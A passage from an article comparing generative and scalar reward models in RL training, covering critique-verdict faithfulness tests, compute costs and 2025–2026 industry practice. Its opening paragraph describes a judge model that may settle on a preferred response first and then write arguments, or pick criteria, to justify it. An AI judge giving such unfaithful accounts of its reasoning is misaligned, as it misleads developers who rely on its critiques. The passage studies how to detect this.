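In models that write the verdict as text, the saturated probabilities in the RRC experiments show that the critique has some influence on the verdict. But the model may have favoured one response before it wrote the first word, and then produced arguments for it. OpenRS rules out one form of this problem, because a program calculates the final score from the verdicts on each criterion. The judge could still choose criteria or bias its verdicts to suit an existing preference, a risk that Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

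The editing test that *RewardExplainer* applied to scalar models can also help show whether a written critique affects the verdict. A developer can replace "60 days" with "30 days" in a response and check whether both the critique and the verdict change. The developer can also keep the responses the same, reverse a claim in the critique, and check whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same without its stated reason, that reason was not decisive.

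### Cost and current practice

To score eight responses, a scalar reward model processes each one once and writes nothing. RRC needs 28 critiques to compare the responses with each other, or 224 with eight votes per comparison. Comparing them with eight anchors instead takes 64 critiques, or 512 with voting. Wang and colleagues reduced the delay by running eight copies of the reward model in parallel. On their hardware, training took 8.2 hours with the scalar model, 10.5 with token probabilities and 11.8 with anchors and voting. The best policy took 44% longer to train than the scalar baseline, which many developers would accept for a gain of eight points on AlpacaEval.

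Larger judges need more compute. Jia and colleagues ran their 235-billion-parameter judge on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step, while generating the policy's responses took 33%. They still describe the overhead as small compared with a scalar model, because much of the scoring can overlap with generation. Smaller developers may not have 128 GPUs available for this.

Developers followed no single standard for open-ended tasks in their technical reports from 2025 and 2026. NVIDIA chose a generative reward model, Amazon chose a scalar one, and *GLM-5* used a mixture of the two. These few reports are not a representative sample of the industry. The mixture in *GLM-5* seems sensible given the evidence, because a scalar model takes little compute and can score most responses, while a slower judge checks for the kinds of error that the scalar model is known to miss.
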